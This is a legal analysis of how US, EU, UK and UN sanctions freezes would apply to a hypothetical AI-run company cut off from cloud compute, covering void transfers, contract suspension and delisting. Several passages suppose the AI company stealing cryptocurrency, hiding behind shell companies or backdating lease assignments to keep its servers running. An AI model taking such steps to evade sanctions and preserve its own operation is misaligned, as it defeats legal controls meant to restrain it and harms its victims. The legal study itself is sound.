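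Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, two American human rights advocates, stopped working with the International Criminal Court because they feared penalties. Smith's nonprofit had been giving prosecutors evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan had been helping with evidence of sexual violence in Afghanistan. In July 2025 they won a preliminary injunction from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine in *Smith v. Trump*. The judge found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment because it covered any speech that helped the prosecutor, even on cases unrelated to the United States or its allies.

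Twelve days later two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, won a permanent injunction in New York. They had advised and trained the prosecutor's staff and written in support of the court's work. In *Rona v. Trump*, Furman (2025) applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to pass. He reasoned that the order restricted speech based on its content, because it barred the professors' speech only when its function or purpose was to benefit Khan.

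Judge Furman relied on a 2010 Supreme Court case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, about Americans who wanted to teach designated terrorist groups to use international law. The Court had also treated the ban on such teaching as a restriction on speech, but upheld it because Congress and the executive branch had given evidence that any help to such groups furthers terrorism. Furman found no comparable evidence about the ICC. The government argued that a broad ban gave it leverage over Khan, but Furman answered that by that reasoning a President could ban almost any speech.

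Just Security pointed out that the injunction protected only Rona and Davis. The order remained in force for everyone else. In October 2026 the government announced sanctions on the ICC as an institution, according to Akram-Boshar's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (2026). That month Furman also protected two American advocacy groups that had sued in July (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*).

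On November 23, a ruling in the groups' case barred the government from punishing any American for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC, or sharing information with three sanctioned Palestinian organizations and a UN official. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that it was the first ruling against these sanctions to protect people who hadn't sued.

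The UN official, Francesca Albanese, is an Italian who investigates Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories. Her case is closer to that of an AI-run company because it was about the rights of the blocked person. The government sanctioned her in July 2025, and her husband and daughter sued. Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the designation in May 2026. The government claimed it was regulating conduct, but Leon wrote that Albanese had done "nothing more than" communicate a message the government disliked, as quoted in Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026). He thought her home, family and other ties in the United States were enough to give her First Amendment protection.

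In June the D.C. Circuit appeals court let the government enforce most of the designation during its appeal (*Cali v. Trump*, 2026). Judge Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that the First Amendment doesn't protect what foreigners say abroad, whatever their ties to the United States. He cited a Supreme Court ruling that this also applies to foreign organizations operating abroad.

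### Whether these rulings help an AI

An AI-run company in the Cayman Islands would probably have no First Amendment claim under Katsas's reasoning. A Delaware company would have a better chance, because American corporations have speech rights. But courts usually explain those rights by pointing to the people who speak through the corporation, and an AI-run company might have no such people. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a language model's output is speech.

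The Americans who won the ICC cases were defending their own speech. A researcher who wanted to interview a blocked AI, or a professor who wanted to teach it international law, could make a similar argument without showing that the AI had any rights. If the professor won, the AI could receive the lessons, but the ruling would not by itself allow anyone to provide the server it needs to run.

A cloud provider would have trouble making the same argument. The advocates and professors provided advice, evidence and legal briefs, and the ban applied to them because of what they said. A provider has to turn off a blocked customer's GPUs no matter what the customer uses them for. Courts have generally applied a more lenient test to sanctions of this kind, such as limits on spending money in an embargoed country, and the government has usually passed it.

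The government could also explain more easily why it needed a total ban. An hour of computing can help a hacking company whatever the company says it is for, whereas evidence about Myanmar doesn't help the ICC prosecute Israelis. This argument would be weaker if OFAC had blocked the company for something narrow, such as copying an American AI model, and a provider wanted only to host the company's published research.

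A foreign company might have a stronger claim under the Fifth Amendment, which protects property. Katsas accepted that foreigners can invoke it for property in the United States, and suggested Albanese might have argued that the government denied her due process over her Washington apartment. A Cayman company with a GPU lease in Texas could try the same argument. It might win the right to see and answer some of the evidence, but the provider would still have to keep the machines off in the meantime.

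## Whether a blocked contract is void, suspended or enforceable later

A contract that a company signed before its designation still exists afterward, although the provider is not allowed to perform it. OFAC's rules void only unlicensed transfers of blocked property. An AI-run company that loses its servers may therefore still have a claim against its provider. The value of that claim depends mostly on ordinary contract law and the provider's terms.

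### Transfers that have no effect

Under the Global Magnitsky rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, an unlicensed transfer of blocked property after designation is "null and void" and gives no one any right in the property. OFAC used the same wording in its 2025 rules on the ICC. Suppose OFAC designates Alpha, the AI-run company from the earlier example, on a Wednesday, and Alpha assigns its GPU lease to Beta on Thursday without a license. Beta gets no right to the GPUs, even if it paid a fair price and the provider's software accepted the new name on the account.

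An assignment on Monday, two days before the designation, could fail too. The rules recognize an earlier transfer only if the provider had written notice of it before the designation or had acknowledged it in writing. This makes it harder to backdate an assignment, but it wouldn't slow down an AI much, which could email the provider in the same second it made the assignment. OFAC would then have to argue that the transfer was a sham or that Alpha still had an interest in the lease.

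OFAC can rescue a void transfer by licensing it later, but only if the license specifically covers past transactions.

The rules also protect a provider that lets a transfer through by mistake. Suppose the provider moves $20,000 of Alpha's credits to Beta's account on Thursday, and Beta spends them. Alpha might later argue that the transfer was void and the provider still owes it the credits. The provider can defeat this argument if it satisfies OFAC that it didn't break the rules willfully, had no reasonable cause to suspect that the transfer needed a license, and reported the mistake promptly once it found out. This protection gives Beta no rights.

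Creditors face a similar rule. If Alpha stole cryptocurrency, its victims could sue and win, but a court order seizing Alpha's unused prepayment would be void without a license. The government can also cancel court orders that creditors already hold. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that IEEPA let the President nullify attachments on frozen Iranian assets and order the assets transferred. Dames & Moore lost its attachments even though it already had a final judgment against Iran.

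### What the provider can't do with the old contract

The provider can't deduct what it is owed from a blocked customer's deposit. Suppose Alpha has a $180,000 deposit with the provider and owes $50,000 for computing it has already used. Deducting the $50,000 would be a setoff, which the Global Magnitsky rules treat as a forbidden transfer, so the provider has to hold the whole $180,000 and wait for its $50,000. A general license does let banks take their normal service charges out of a blocked account.

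It is less clear whether the provider can cancel the contract. Suspending the account is safe because the provider has to stop the service anyway. But canceling a prepaid lease would end the customer's right to the unused compute, so it is probably a prohibited transfer. A cautious provider would want a license before canceling the lease and keeping the money.

A provider might try to avoid this problem with a clause that automatically ends the contract on the day of a designation. This might not work either, because fulfilling a condition also counts as a transfer. No court seems to have ruled on such a clause in a cloud contract. OFAC would have a decent argument, because the court in *Zarmach* held that only a licensed transfer ends a blocked interest.

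### The provider's protection from lawsuits

IEEPA protects people who obey a freeze in two ways. Complying with OFAC's rules is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation, to the extent of that compliance (statutory text as reproduced by Justia). The statute also bars courts from holding anyone liable for something they did or failed to do in good faith while relying on the sanctions rules.

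The discharge is easiest to apply to money. If the provider owes Alpha a $900,000 refund and puts that amount in a blocked account because the rules require it, the provider has paid its debt. From then on, Alpha has to seek the money from that account.

If the provider turns off the machines and keeps the $900,000 prepayment, its debt to the customer probably survives, though this is an inference from the statute's wording. The words "to the extent thereof" suggest that compliance discharges only as much of the debt as the provider has dealt with, and a provider that keeps the money hasn't dealt with any of it. The statute could be read more broadly, so that obeying the freeze ends the whole obligation, but that would let a private company keep a customer's money because of a freeze, when Congress wrote the statute to leave title with the owner.

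The good-faith protection should prevent Alpha from winning damages for the shutdown itself, such as the profits it lost while its servers were off.

Courts have read the IEEPA liability shield broadly. In the Ninth Circuit's *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026), a customer accused the bank of discriminating by national origin and citizenship. According to Global Sanctions' *US appeals court judgment on IEEPA liability shield* (2026), Nia argued that the bank had gone further than the Iran rules required, since they target people who ordinarily live in Iran and don't require banks to monitor or close accounts because of nationality. The court ruled against Nia, holding that the shield isn't limited to actions the rules specifically require.

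This ruling could matter a lot to a provider that suspects some of its customers are fronts for a blocked AI but can't tell which ones. If it suspended 50 accounts in good faith to stop one, the other 49 customers might have no remedy.

The provider would still have to prove its good faith. In *Ekopel v. Citibank* (2024), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss a lawsuit on the ground of good faith because the bank hadn't supplied enough evidence, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Wire Transfer Gone Wrong*. The bank got the case dismissed for other reasons.

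Once OFAC delists Alpha or licenses a payment, the provider can no longer claim in good faith that it is withholding the money because of sanctions.

### Suing, winning and collecting

The general license for legal work lets a blocked company sue its provider in an American court or start an arbitration. But the company needs a specific license to agree to a settlement that would change anyone's rights in blocked property, and another to collect what it wins.

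Courts have also let a blocked party win a judgment that no one is yet allowed to pay. The main example is Cubic's dispute with Iran's defense ministry over the undelivered air combat training system. The arbitrators awarded the ministry $2.8 million plus 12 percent simple interest from September 1991, which added roughly $1.9 million. The ministry asked a federal court to confirm the award, which would turn it into a court judgment.

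Cubic objected that confirming the arbitration award to Iran's Ministry of Defense would violate American public policy, since sanctions prohibited it from paying the ministry without a license. Fisher (2011), in *Ministry of Defense of Iran v. Cubic Defense*, rejected the argument for the Ninth Circuit. He wrote that confirming the award transferred no wealth to Iran, and that OFAC could license Cubic to pay into a blocked account in the ministry's name. The US government had told the court it supported confirmation, and he gave its view great weight.

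Cubic also complained that it was in a "nightmare position" because paying the judgment it owed would be a crime. Fisher answered that OFAC might grant a license and that, if it didn't, Cubic could ask the court to postpone enforcement.

Cubic also lost its argument that interest shouldn't build up after the judgment because the sanctions, not Cubic, were preventing payment. Fisher held that the federal statute, which says interest "shall be allowed" on a money judgment, left no room for an exception. The opinion doesn't discuss IEEPA's good-faith protection, so a future debtor might still raise it.

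Cubic wrote to OFAC about a license eight days after the ruling. OFAC then allowed Cubic to pay under *License No. IA 18173*, but only into a blocked account, according to a commentary published with the license. The ministry never received the money, which went to the Americans who held terrorism judgments.

An AI-run company could try to follow the ministry's example, but its case would be harder. Courts strongly favor confirming foreign arbitration awards, an advantage the company would lack in an ordinary lawsuit, and the government might oppose it. The company would do best to seek a refund of the $900,000 the provider had not earned, rather than damages, because the provider was only obeying the law when it turned off the machines. Any judgment the company won would be blocked property.

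### Illegality, frustration and force majeure

Whether the company has a claim depends on how the freeze affects the provider's duty to perform. Contract law excuses a party when a new law forbids it to perform. American lawyers usually call this impracticability. English lawyers call it supervening illegality or frustration, which ends a contract when a later event makes performance unlawful or radically different from what the parties agreed. The parties can also include a force majeure clause, which sets out what happens after specified events beyond their control.

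In American law, a temporary obstacle normally suspends the duty to perform. The duty returns when the obstacle ends, unless performing then would be much more burdensome than performing on time. Suppose OFAC blocks Alpha by mistake and delists it after six weeks. The provider could fairly easily supply the missing six weeks of computing. After a four-year freeze, the original GPUs might be scrap or serving someone else, and a court would probably excuse the provider from delivering them.

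The same question came up in London after the United States froze Libyan government property in January 1986. Libyan Arab Foreign Bank tried to withdraw almost $300 million from the London branch of Bankers Trust, an American bank, which refused to pay. According to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, the Libyan bank sued and won, and the banknote was the key to its success.

As a fallback, the Libyan bank had argued that the freeze had frustrated the contract, so it could recover its money under a 1943 English statute on frustrated contracts. The judge thought the claim would have failed because the freeze had only suspended Bankers Trust's obligations. He also noted that the statute covers only money paid "in pursuance of" the contract, and the Libyan bank had no obligation to make deposits. A customer that had paid for a compute lease on the dates the contract required would have a better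 argument on the second point.

A blocked company might prefer frustration to suspension. If the contract is only suspended, the company has a right to future computing that loses value every month. If frustration ends the contract, the company may be able to claim its unearned prepayment as a debt. The money would go into a blocked account and earn interest.

An express clause can override all of this. In *Lamesa v. Cynergy* (2020), a British bank stopped paying interest on a loan after the United States sanctioned the lender's owner, because it feared being sanctioned too if it paid. According to Blackstone Chambers, the case depended on the meaning of a particular provision in the loan agreement. The English Court of Appeal held that the bank was justified in withholding the interest, as Open Legal Blog Archive reports.

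Cloud providers write their own standard terms, so the clauses that cover a sanctions freeze will probably favor them. A force majeure clause might excuse the provider from performing during the freeze, let it end the contract after 90 days, and contain no refund terms.

### Letters of credit for aircraft in Russia

The most recent high-level English authority on suspended payments is the UK Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Constitution Aircraft Leasing (Ireland) 3 Ltd*, known as *Celestial*. Irish companies had leased aircraft to two Russian airlines. Sberbank, a Russian bank, had issued letters of credit as security, and the London branch of UniCredit, a German bank, had promised to pay on them. On March 1, 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain banned anyone from providing funds "in connection with" an arrangement for making aircraft available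 in Russia.

The Irish companies canceled the leases that month and demanded payment from UniCredit. The bank applied for British licenses and paid once it had them. By then the two sides disputed only interest and legal costs.

The High Court sided with the Irish companies because the airlines had received the aircraft long before the ban. The Court of Appeal reversed this, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal. It reasoned that the ban was deliberately wide and that the licensing system could deal with unfair results. UniCredit therefore couldn't lawfully pay until it had the licenses, even though the money was going to Ireland.

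The parties agreed that if this was right, UniCredit's obligation had been suspended and no interest had built up in the meantime. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the obligation was suspended. The parties also agreed that interest ran again from the grant of the licenses until the bank paid, according to Ashurst's *Do UK sanctions excuse a confirming bank from making payment?*.

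Canceling the leases didn't help the Irish companies. Ashurst explains that the Supreme Court thought it would be absurd if people could avoid the ban by writing leases that made payment due after termination. An AI-run company might similarly try ending its compute lease and claiming the refund as a separate debt, but a British court would probably reject that argument.

The Supreme Court also considered a British statute that protects anyone who acts in the "reasonable belief" that they are complying with sanctions. It held that the statute gives a defense to a lawsuit over the debt itself, as well as over interest and legal costs. The Court of Appeal had thought the statute didn't cover debts. The protection presumably lasts only while the belief is reasonable, so a debtor that kept refusing to pay after getting a license would lose it.

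The British test is stricter than IEEPA's in one way, because an honest mistake must also be reasonable. The High Court found that UniCredit sincerely but unreasonably believed the ban applied to it. The Court of Appeal decided that the belief was reasonable.

*Celestial* is an imperfect guide to cases where the customer is blocked, because none of the Irish companies was under sanctions and the ban concerned aircraft, not frozen property. An AI-run company on a sanctions list would find it much harder to get a license for payment to itself.

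### Iran's prepaid tanks

The Iranian defense ministry that won against Cubic also had a much bigger claim in London. In the 1970s, Iran ordered 1,500 Chieftain tanks and 250 armored recovery vehicles from International Military Services (IMS), a company owned by the British government. Iran paid an estimated £650 million (Guernsey Press, 2022). The contracts ended in February 1979, after the Iranian revolution, and the two sides argued over the balance for decades.

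Phillips (2019), in *Ministry of Defence & Support for Armed Forces of the Islamic Republic*, set out the history. In 2001 arbitrators awarded the ministry £140.6 million, with interest from July 1984. A Dutch court later cut the main sum to £127.7 million. In December 2002 IMS paid £382.5 million into an English court as security, which had grown to just over £500 million by 2019.

The European Union sanctioned the ministry in June 2008, and everyone accepted that IMS could no longer pay it. In 2012 the ministry asked the English court for a judgment anyway, and for a declaration that the court was holding the money for its benefit. In March 2017 it applied for a British license so that the money could be paid to Iran's central bank, which was no longer under sanctions. It still had no answer when Phillips heard the case in May 2019.

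Phillips had to decide whether IMS owed interest for the years in which it wasn't allowed to pay. EU sanctions contain a "no claims" clause, which forbids anyone to satisfy a sanctioned party's claim over a contract or transaction whose performance the sanctions affected. The debt was much older than the sanctions, but Phillips reasoned that the ministry was claiming interest for the period after 2008 only because the sanctions had stopped IMS from paying. He therefore ruled that the ministry couldn't recover interest for that period.

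The ministry appealed, arguing that an arbitration award isn't a "transaction" and that losing the interest was a disproportionate interference with its property. The Court of Appeal ruled for IMS in 2020, according to Pinsent Masons. In *Ministry of Defence & Support for Armed Forces of the Islamic Republic*, Newey (2020) stressed that the case didn't affect the main sum or the interest up to 2008. Only about £20 million was at stake, partly because interest rates had been so low since 2008.

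Britain settled the debt in March 2022. In *Ministry of Defence Financial Update*, Wallace (2022) told Parliament that he had authorized the release of £393.8 million on March 10. About two-thirds of this must have been interest and costs. British foreign secretary Liz Truss said the payment complied with sanctions and the money would be set aside only for humanitarian goods, according to ThePrint's *UK pays Iran USD 530 mln debt for unfulfilled tanks order*. The settlement was also key to freeing Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, a British-Iranian woman held in Iran, as Guernsey Press reported.

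The tank case is good evidence that a prepaid customer's claim can survive many years of sanctions, but weaker evidence that an AI-run company would ever be paid. Iran had a government to negotiate for it, an arbitration award, and hundreds of millions of pounds held by the court as security, none of which a small company with a $900,000 claim would have.

The two Iranian cases also differed on interest. Cubic had to pay it on a judgment that it couldn't lawfully satisfy, but IMS didn't. Four years of simple interest at 5 percent on a $900,000 debt would be $180,000. A customer whose provider is in Europe might lose this amount, while one with an American judgment might keep the right to it.

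### When credits expire during a freeze

A customer can lose a prepaid balance under the provider's own terms even when the sanctions rules leave it in place. Cloud contracts often require the customer to promise that it isn't under sanctions, and let the provider suspend or close the account if that changes. They may also set an expiry date for unused credits, rule out refunds, and let the provider delete stored data some time after an account closes.

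Suppose Alpha buys $240,000 of nonrefundable credits on January 1, and they expire at the end of the year. Alpha uses $20,000 a month until OFAC designates it on April 1, when it has $180,000 left. OFAC delists it 18 months later. The freeze does not take away Alpha's title to the credits, but they expire nine months before the delisting.

Alpha could rely on *Zarmach* to argue that the provider had no right to set the balance to zero without a license. The provider could answer that it didn't transfer anything, because Alpha had only ever owned credits that expired on December 31. The provider could add that it kept Alpha out of the account in good faith, so Alpha can't sue it for the missed chance to spend the credits.

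The provider's argument seems slightly stronger if the credits' expiry date was fixed from the start. It is weaker if the provider closed the account after the designation and canceled the credits early, because it deliberately ended a blocked right.

A large buyer might protect itself in advance by negotiating a clause that pauses the expiry of its credits while the law prevents it from using the service, or one that refunds unused credits in cash. An AI that opened an account by accepting the standard terms probably couldn't get either clause.

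Deleted data is a bigger problem. If the provider's system erases Alpha's files 30 days after closing its account, and those files contain the only copy of the AI's weights, a court can't restore them by declaring the deletion void. Alpha might not get compensation either, unless it could show that the provider acted in bad faith.

### What comes back after delisting

The Global Magnitsky rules don't seem to specify what happens to an old contract when OFAC delists the customer, so the answer has to come from general principles. Cash is the simplest case, since the delisted company can withdraw its money from the blocked account with the interest it has earned.

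When the freeze ends, an undisputed debt becomes payable, and the company can enforce any judgment it won while blocked. It would still have to meet the deadline for any new lawsuit, which in New York is normally six years for breach of contract. A court might not extend that deadline for a blocked company, since OFAC's general license would have let it sue at any point.

When a freeze ends, the company regains its right to computing only if the contract still provides for it. If a three-year GPU lease is frozen for its second year, the company can probably use the GPUs again in the third year and may have a claim for the money it paid for the second. If the whole term runs out during the freeze, the company can ask for a refund but probably can't insist on new machines.

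Delisting also doesn't cure earlier violations. Alpha's assignment of its lease to Beta presumably stays void unless OFAC licenses it, and a provider that secretly kept Alpha's servers running while Alpha was blocked can still face a fine.

The company's old provider may also refuse to sell it anything more. Delisting removes the ban on doing business with the company but doesn't oblige anyone to renew its lease, and a provider that has spent two years reporting the company's property to OFAC may not want to keep it as a customer.

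## European, British and United Nations freezes, and providers outside the United States

An AI-run company that lost its American cloud accounts might look for a provider in Finland or Britain. An OFAC designation doesn't in itself require a Finnish provider to freeze anything, so the EU would have to designate the customer separately. Since 2019 the EU has had a sanctions program for cyberattacks from outside its borders, and Britain has a similar one. But EU designations need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so a company that moved quickly might get some months of service before it was designated.

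Even a designation might not clearly cut off a company's access to its servers. American rules ban services to a blocked person outright. An ordinary EU freeze covers assets and has no general ban on services, so a provider has to work out whether an hour of computing is an asset.

### Funds and economic resources

The EU's freeze over the war in Ukraine is a useful example because other EU programs use the same terms. Mondaq's *Control-based restrictions under Article 2 of Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* quotes the two duties the freeze imposes. People and companies bound by EU law must freeze all funds and economic resources "belonging to, owned, held or controlled by" a designated person, and they must not make funds or economic resources available to that person, directly or indirectly.

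"Funds" are money and other financial assets, such as bank balances, shares and debts. "Economic resources" are all other assets, tangible or intangible, that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services. British law uses nearly the same definitions.

A refund that a provider owes is a debt, so it counts as funds. A compute lease or a balance of prepaid credits is at least an economic resource, because it is an intangible asset that gets its owner a service. The European Commission's *Asset Freeze and Prohibition to Make Funds and Economic Resources Available* (2023), a set of FAQs, treats a shareholder's voting rights as an intangible economic resource too. In May 2026 the Commission updated its FAQs on the freeze, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Updated Commission FAQs* (2026), a Maltese government notice.

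A freeze on funds stops almost any use of them, while a freeze on economic resources only stops the owner from using them to obtain funds, goods or services. For example, a designated person can go on living in a frozen villa but can't rent it out. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) takes the same view in its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, which permit a designated person's everyday use of their own resources for "personal consumption".

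An AI-run company might compare its GPUs to the villa, since it has already paid for them and only wants to keep using them. The comparison is weak for prepaid credits, because spending them exchanges an asset for a service, which the freeze forbids. It is a little stronger for a machine that the company leases outright, but only if the company doesn't use the machine to earn money, for example by having an AI write software for clients on it.

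Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), national authorities can release frozen assets for a few purposes, including legal fees and routine charges for holding or maintaining the assets. A provider storing files for a customer whose assets are frozen could ask for its storage fees to be paid as routine charges. The European Commission expects those who hold frozen assets to avoid "disproportionate prejudice" to the owner. Erasing the only copy of an AI's weights would probably cause such prejudice, especially if the weights cost little to store.

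### Whether computing time is an economic resource

The second duty, not to make economic resources available, matters most when the provider doesn't need more money from the customer, for example because the customer paid before its designation or a friend is paying its bills. The provider could then argue that it is only supplying a service, which the freeze doesn't expressly cover.

The Commission rejected the general form of this argument in a June 2020 opinion. Mayer Brown's *Asset Freeze Measures Fully Extend to Controlled Entities and Cover Services* (2020) explains that services and labor can be economic resources, but only insofar as the designated person can use them to obtain funds, goods or services. The opinion isn't binding, but the law firm expected national authorities to follow it. The firm also complained that the opinion didn't make clear which services would meet the test.

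Computing for a commercial AI-run company seems to meet the definition easily. The company can use GPU time to build software that it sells, and a hacking company can use it to steal cryptocurrency. An AI that used its server only to maintain a free archive of old books would have a better argument that the server is not covered. But the definition covers assets that "may be used" to obtain money, and the same server could start doing paid work within minutes, with little way for the provider to know.

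Courts are also likely to read the freeze broadly. Chambers' *The CJEU clarifies key issues on the adoption of enforcement measures* reports that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, called a broad reading of the freezing definitions "indispensable" to prevent circumvention. The Court referred to that opinion in its reasoning. However, the case concerned enforcement against a sanctioned party's assets and did not involve servers.

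Britain's official guidance has moved in the same direction. According to Mayer Brown, OFSI told companies in January 2020 that they could generally provide services to designated persons but would need a license to receive payment. This did not fit easily with OFSI's decision the previous year to fine Telia Carrier UK, a telecom company, £146,341 for helping to connect international phone calls to SyriaTel, a designated Syrian phone network.

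In an answer added in July 2025, OFSI said that economic resources can include access to a telecommunications network and the provision of services, such as software and consultancy. It cited the Telia case and a 2022 case about a wine competition, in which the economic resource was publicity for a winery. By the same reasoning, a cluster of GPUs can almost certainly be an economic resource.

OFSI still says the answer depends on the facts. It generally expects a breach where the designated person would be likely to exchange the resource for funds, goods or services. A customer can rarely resell computing time itself, but it can sell what it produces with that time. A British provider could rely on this distinction, but it would risk a criminal charge to keep one customer's business.

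### The United Nations and Internet hosting

The UN Security Council has addressed hosting more directly in its sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, which require every member country to freeze the funds and economic resources of people and groups on a UN list. The resolutions specify that this covers resources of every kind, including those used to provide Internet hosting or related services in support of the listed groups.

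That wording could cover only what hosting requires, such as servers and the money to rent them. But according to Mayer Brown, guidelines that the Security Council's Al-Qaida sanctions committee approved in February 2015 treat "internet hosting or related services" as economic resources themselves. Under this reading, a provider that gives a listed group free server space breaches the freeze even if it never handles the group's money.

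The guidelines support treating compute as an economic resource elsewhere, because the EU and Britain both carry out UN freezes through the concepts of funds and economic resources. The UK government's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions*, for example, describes a freeze on both that extends to entities a designated person owns or controls. A UN freeze would also apply in countries that have no sanctions programs of their own.

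But this UN freeze would rarely apply to an AI-run company, because the company would have to be on the list, and listing requires an association with Al-Qaida or the Islamic State. A company might qualify for listing by hosting either group's propaganda for a fee, but not by stealing cryptocurrency to buy GPUs, unless some of the money went to either group.

### A sale agreed before the freeze

The best European precedent on contracts made before a party was listed comes from the EU's version of the Al-Qaida freeze. The owners of a property in Berlin agreed to sell it, and the EU put one of the buyers on its list before the sale was complete. In Germany, a buyer becomes the owner only when the land registry records the transfer. In December 2004 a notary, Karl Alich, asked the registry to record it, and the registry refused.

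The Court of Justice decided the case, *Möllendorf*, in October 2007. The Court's press release, *A sale of immovable property must not be completed* (2007), explains that the freeze prohibited the final registration. Agence Europe's *Anti-terrorist provisions ban transfer of real estate to individuals linked to Al-Qaida* (2007) adds that the freeze applied even though the sellers had signed the contract before the relevant law existed. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, had recommended this result in May, according to Agence Europe's *According to Advocate General, anti-terrorism measures prohibit transfer of ownership of property* (2007).

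The Court reasoned that registration would make an economic resource available to the buyer, even though the buyer was giving something of equal value in return. So if the EU designated Alpha, the AI-run company from earlier sections, halfway through a prepaid two-year lease, its Finnish provider couldn't lawfully deliver the rest, just as an American provider couldn't.

Buying computing time does not always give a customer as much control as buying a house. The Court described "making available" as covering whatever acts a person needs to get full power of disposal over an asset, and the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 17.10.2017 on the making of funds or economic resources* (2017) uses the same idea. A customer that rents a whole physical server has something close to that power for the length of the lease, while one that sends questions to an AI model over an API gets only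 answers. A Finnish provider might therefore have a better defense if it had sold Alpha API access, though Alpha could presumably sell those answers too.

EU law makes some allowance for old contracts, but mainly for payments under them. The European Commission says a designated employee can keep their job if the employer pays their salary into a frozen account. A provider can't put GPU hours into a frozen account, so it would have to stop the machines and hold any refund there.

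### Control and shell companies

European law is in one way better suited than OFAC's 50 Percent Rule to dealing with a company that uses shell companies, because control can be enough without ownership. Under the Commission's test, quoted in Mayer Brown (2021), a designated person controls another entity if they can and do exert "a decisive influence" over its conduct. EU authorities then presume that the control covers all the entity's assets unless the entity proves otherwise.

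The Court of Justice accepted in March 2026 that a freeze can cover the funds of a company that hasn't been designated, if a designated person owns, holds or controls those funds. Agence Europe's *Assets of a company not sanctioned by EU can be frozen* reports that two Lithuanian banks had frozen EM System's accounts because a designated Belarusian held 50 percent of the company. PwC's *ECJ* (2026) describes later rulings in three Italian cases that let authorities freeze assets held through trusts. In one case, the person who set up the trust had stopped being a beneficiary before the EU designated them in 2022.

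Britain also looks at control, but it counts shares differently. If one designated person owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, the European Commission adds the stakes together and treats the company as owned by designated persons. OFSI normally would not add them together unless the two had a joint arrangement or one controlled the other's rights.

Alpha's sister company Beta, which the same AI runs, would still be hard to reach because, as under the American cyber order, the AI that controls it might not count as a person. But if Alpha itself gives Beta orders or pays its bills, an EU provider should freeze Beta's account without waiting for a new designation.

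Even if Alpha transferred its lease to Beta the day before its designation, the freeze would cover the lease as long as there were reasonable grounds to believe that Alpha still controlled it. The European Commission says the date of the transfer doesn't matter. It suggests looking at how close the two parties are, how independent the new owner is, and whether earlier gifts between them were similar.

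### The EU's direct bans on compute

In October 2025 the EU's 19th package of sanctions against Russia directly banned the supply of AI services and high-performance computing. This is much simpler than a freeze because nobody has to decide whether these services are economic resources. Baker McKenzie's *EU issues new FAQ guidance on Nord Stream transaction ban* (2026) notes that the Commission followed up with guidance in January 2026.

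The European Commission's guidance, *Provision of Services* (2026), explains that the bans cover the Russian government and all companies and other entities established in Russia, whether or not they are on a list. The ban on AI services covers access to hosted models, including chatbots and code generators, and to platforms where customers can train, adapt or run their own. The ban on high-performance computing covers GPUs and similar chips, whether the customer rents a virtual machine, a whole server or time on a supercomputer.

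Ordinary cloud services are still largely outside these bans. The European Commission says cloud services generally don't fall under a separate ban on IT consultancy, although certain software is banned even if the customer only uses it through the cloud. A Russian company could perhaps keep a basic website on a European server, but it couldn't run an AI there.

Under these rules, an AI-run company registered in Moscow would lose its European compute even if it had never harmed anyone, while one registered in the Cayman Islands would generally be unaffected. But EU providers may not serve a Cayman subsidiary of a Russian company if the computing is really for the parent. They also can't get around the bans by supplying Russia through their own subsidiaries in other countries.

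The service bans stop the computing but don't freeze the customer's money, so a Russian company that isn't designated might be able to get its unused prepayment back, as long as no other sanction prevents the payment. A freeze, by contrast, covers the customer's property and stops the computing only indirectly.

The EU has kept adding sanctions since then. It adopted a 20th package on April 23, 2026 (Gergondet, *EU adopts 20th package against Russia, parallel sanctions on Belarus*, 2026), and CoinGeek reported new restrictions on cybersecurity services to Russia. Reports on the next two packages don't mention compute. EU ambassadors agreed in July on the 21st, which concentrated on banks, crypto firms and oil (Xinhua, *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia*, 2026). The Commission's November proposal for the 22nd would remove about 60 Russian banks from the SWIFT payment messaging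 system and tighten restrictions on crypto platforms (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026).

The EU could write a similar ban for AI-run companies, but it would need to define them. Company registers make it easy to check whether a company is "established in Russia", but no register lists the companies whose decisions an AI makes.

### When American law reaches a foreign provider

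Suppose Alpha rents GPUs from a locally owned data center in Malaysia instead of one in Europe. The provider isn't a US person, and Alpha isn't on a UN, EU or British list. OFAC's service ban doesn't apply to the provider directly, but IEEPA makes it illegal for anyone to *cause* a US person to violate sanctions. A foreign company can therefore be liable if its business passes through the United States at some point.

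Dollar payments are the most common link, because banks settle most international ones through accounts in the United States. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a Singapore company that supplied telecom equipment for Iranian energy projects, agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million. It had used dollars from its Singapore bank account to pay for work on those projects, which caused American banks to handle payments connected with Iran. Alpha's provider could avoid this particular problem by taking payment in Malaysian ringgit.

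Technology can also link a foreign provider to the United States. In 2020 SITA, a Geneva-based company that provides communications and software to airlines, settled with OFAC for about $7.8 million over services to several blocked airlines, including Iran's Mahan Air. Some of those services ran on US servers or sent messages through them, and another used US-origin software. This is probably the closest precedent for a foreign compute provider with a blocked customer.

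It isn't clear how far the SITA case extends to American chips. The Malaysian provider may have bought its Nvidia GPUs years before it met Alpha, and Alpha only rents remote access to them. American export controls have generally treated remote access differently from shipping a chip, although the Commerce Department has warned about some military uses. But serving Alpha could easily involve a US person if the provider's billing system runs in Virginia or an American company maintains its software.

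An American engineer in Kuala Lumpur is still a US person, so they can't work on Alpha's machines, even if all of their colleagues can.

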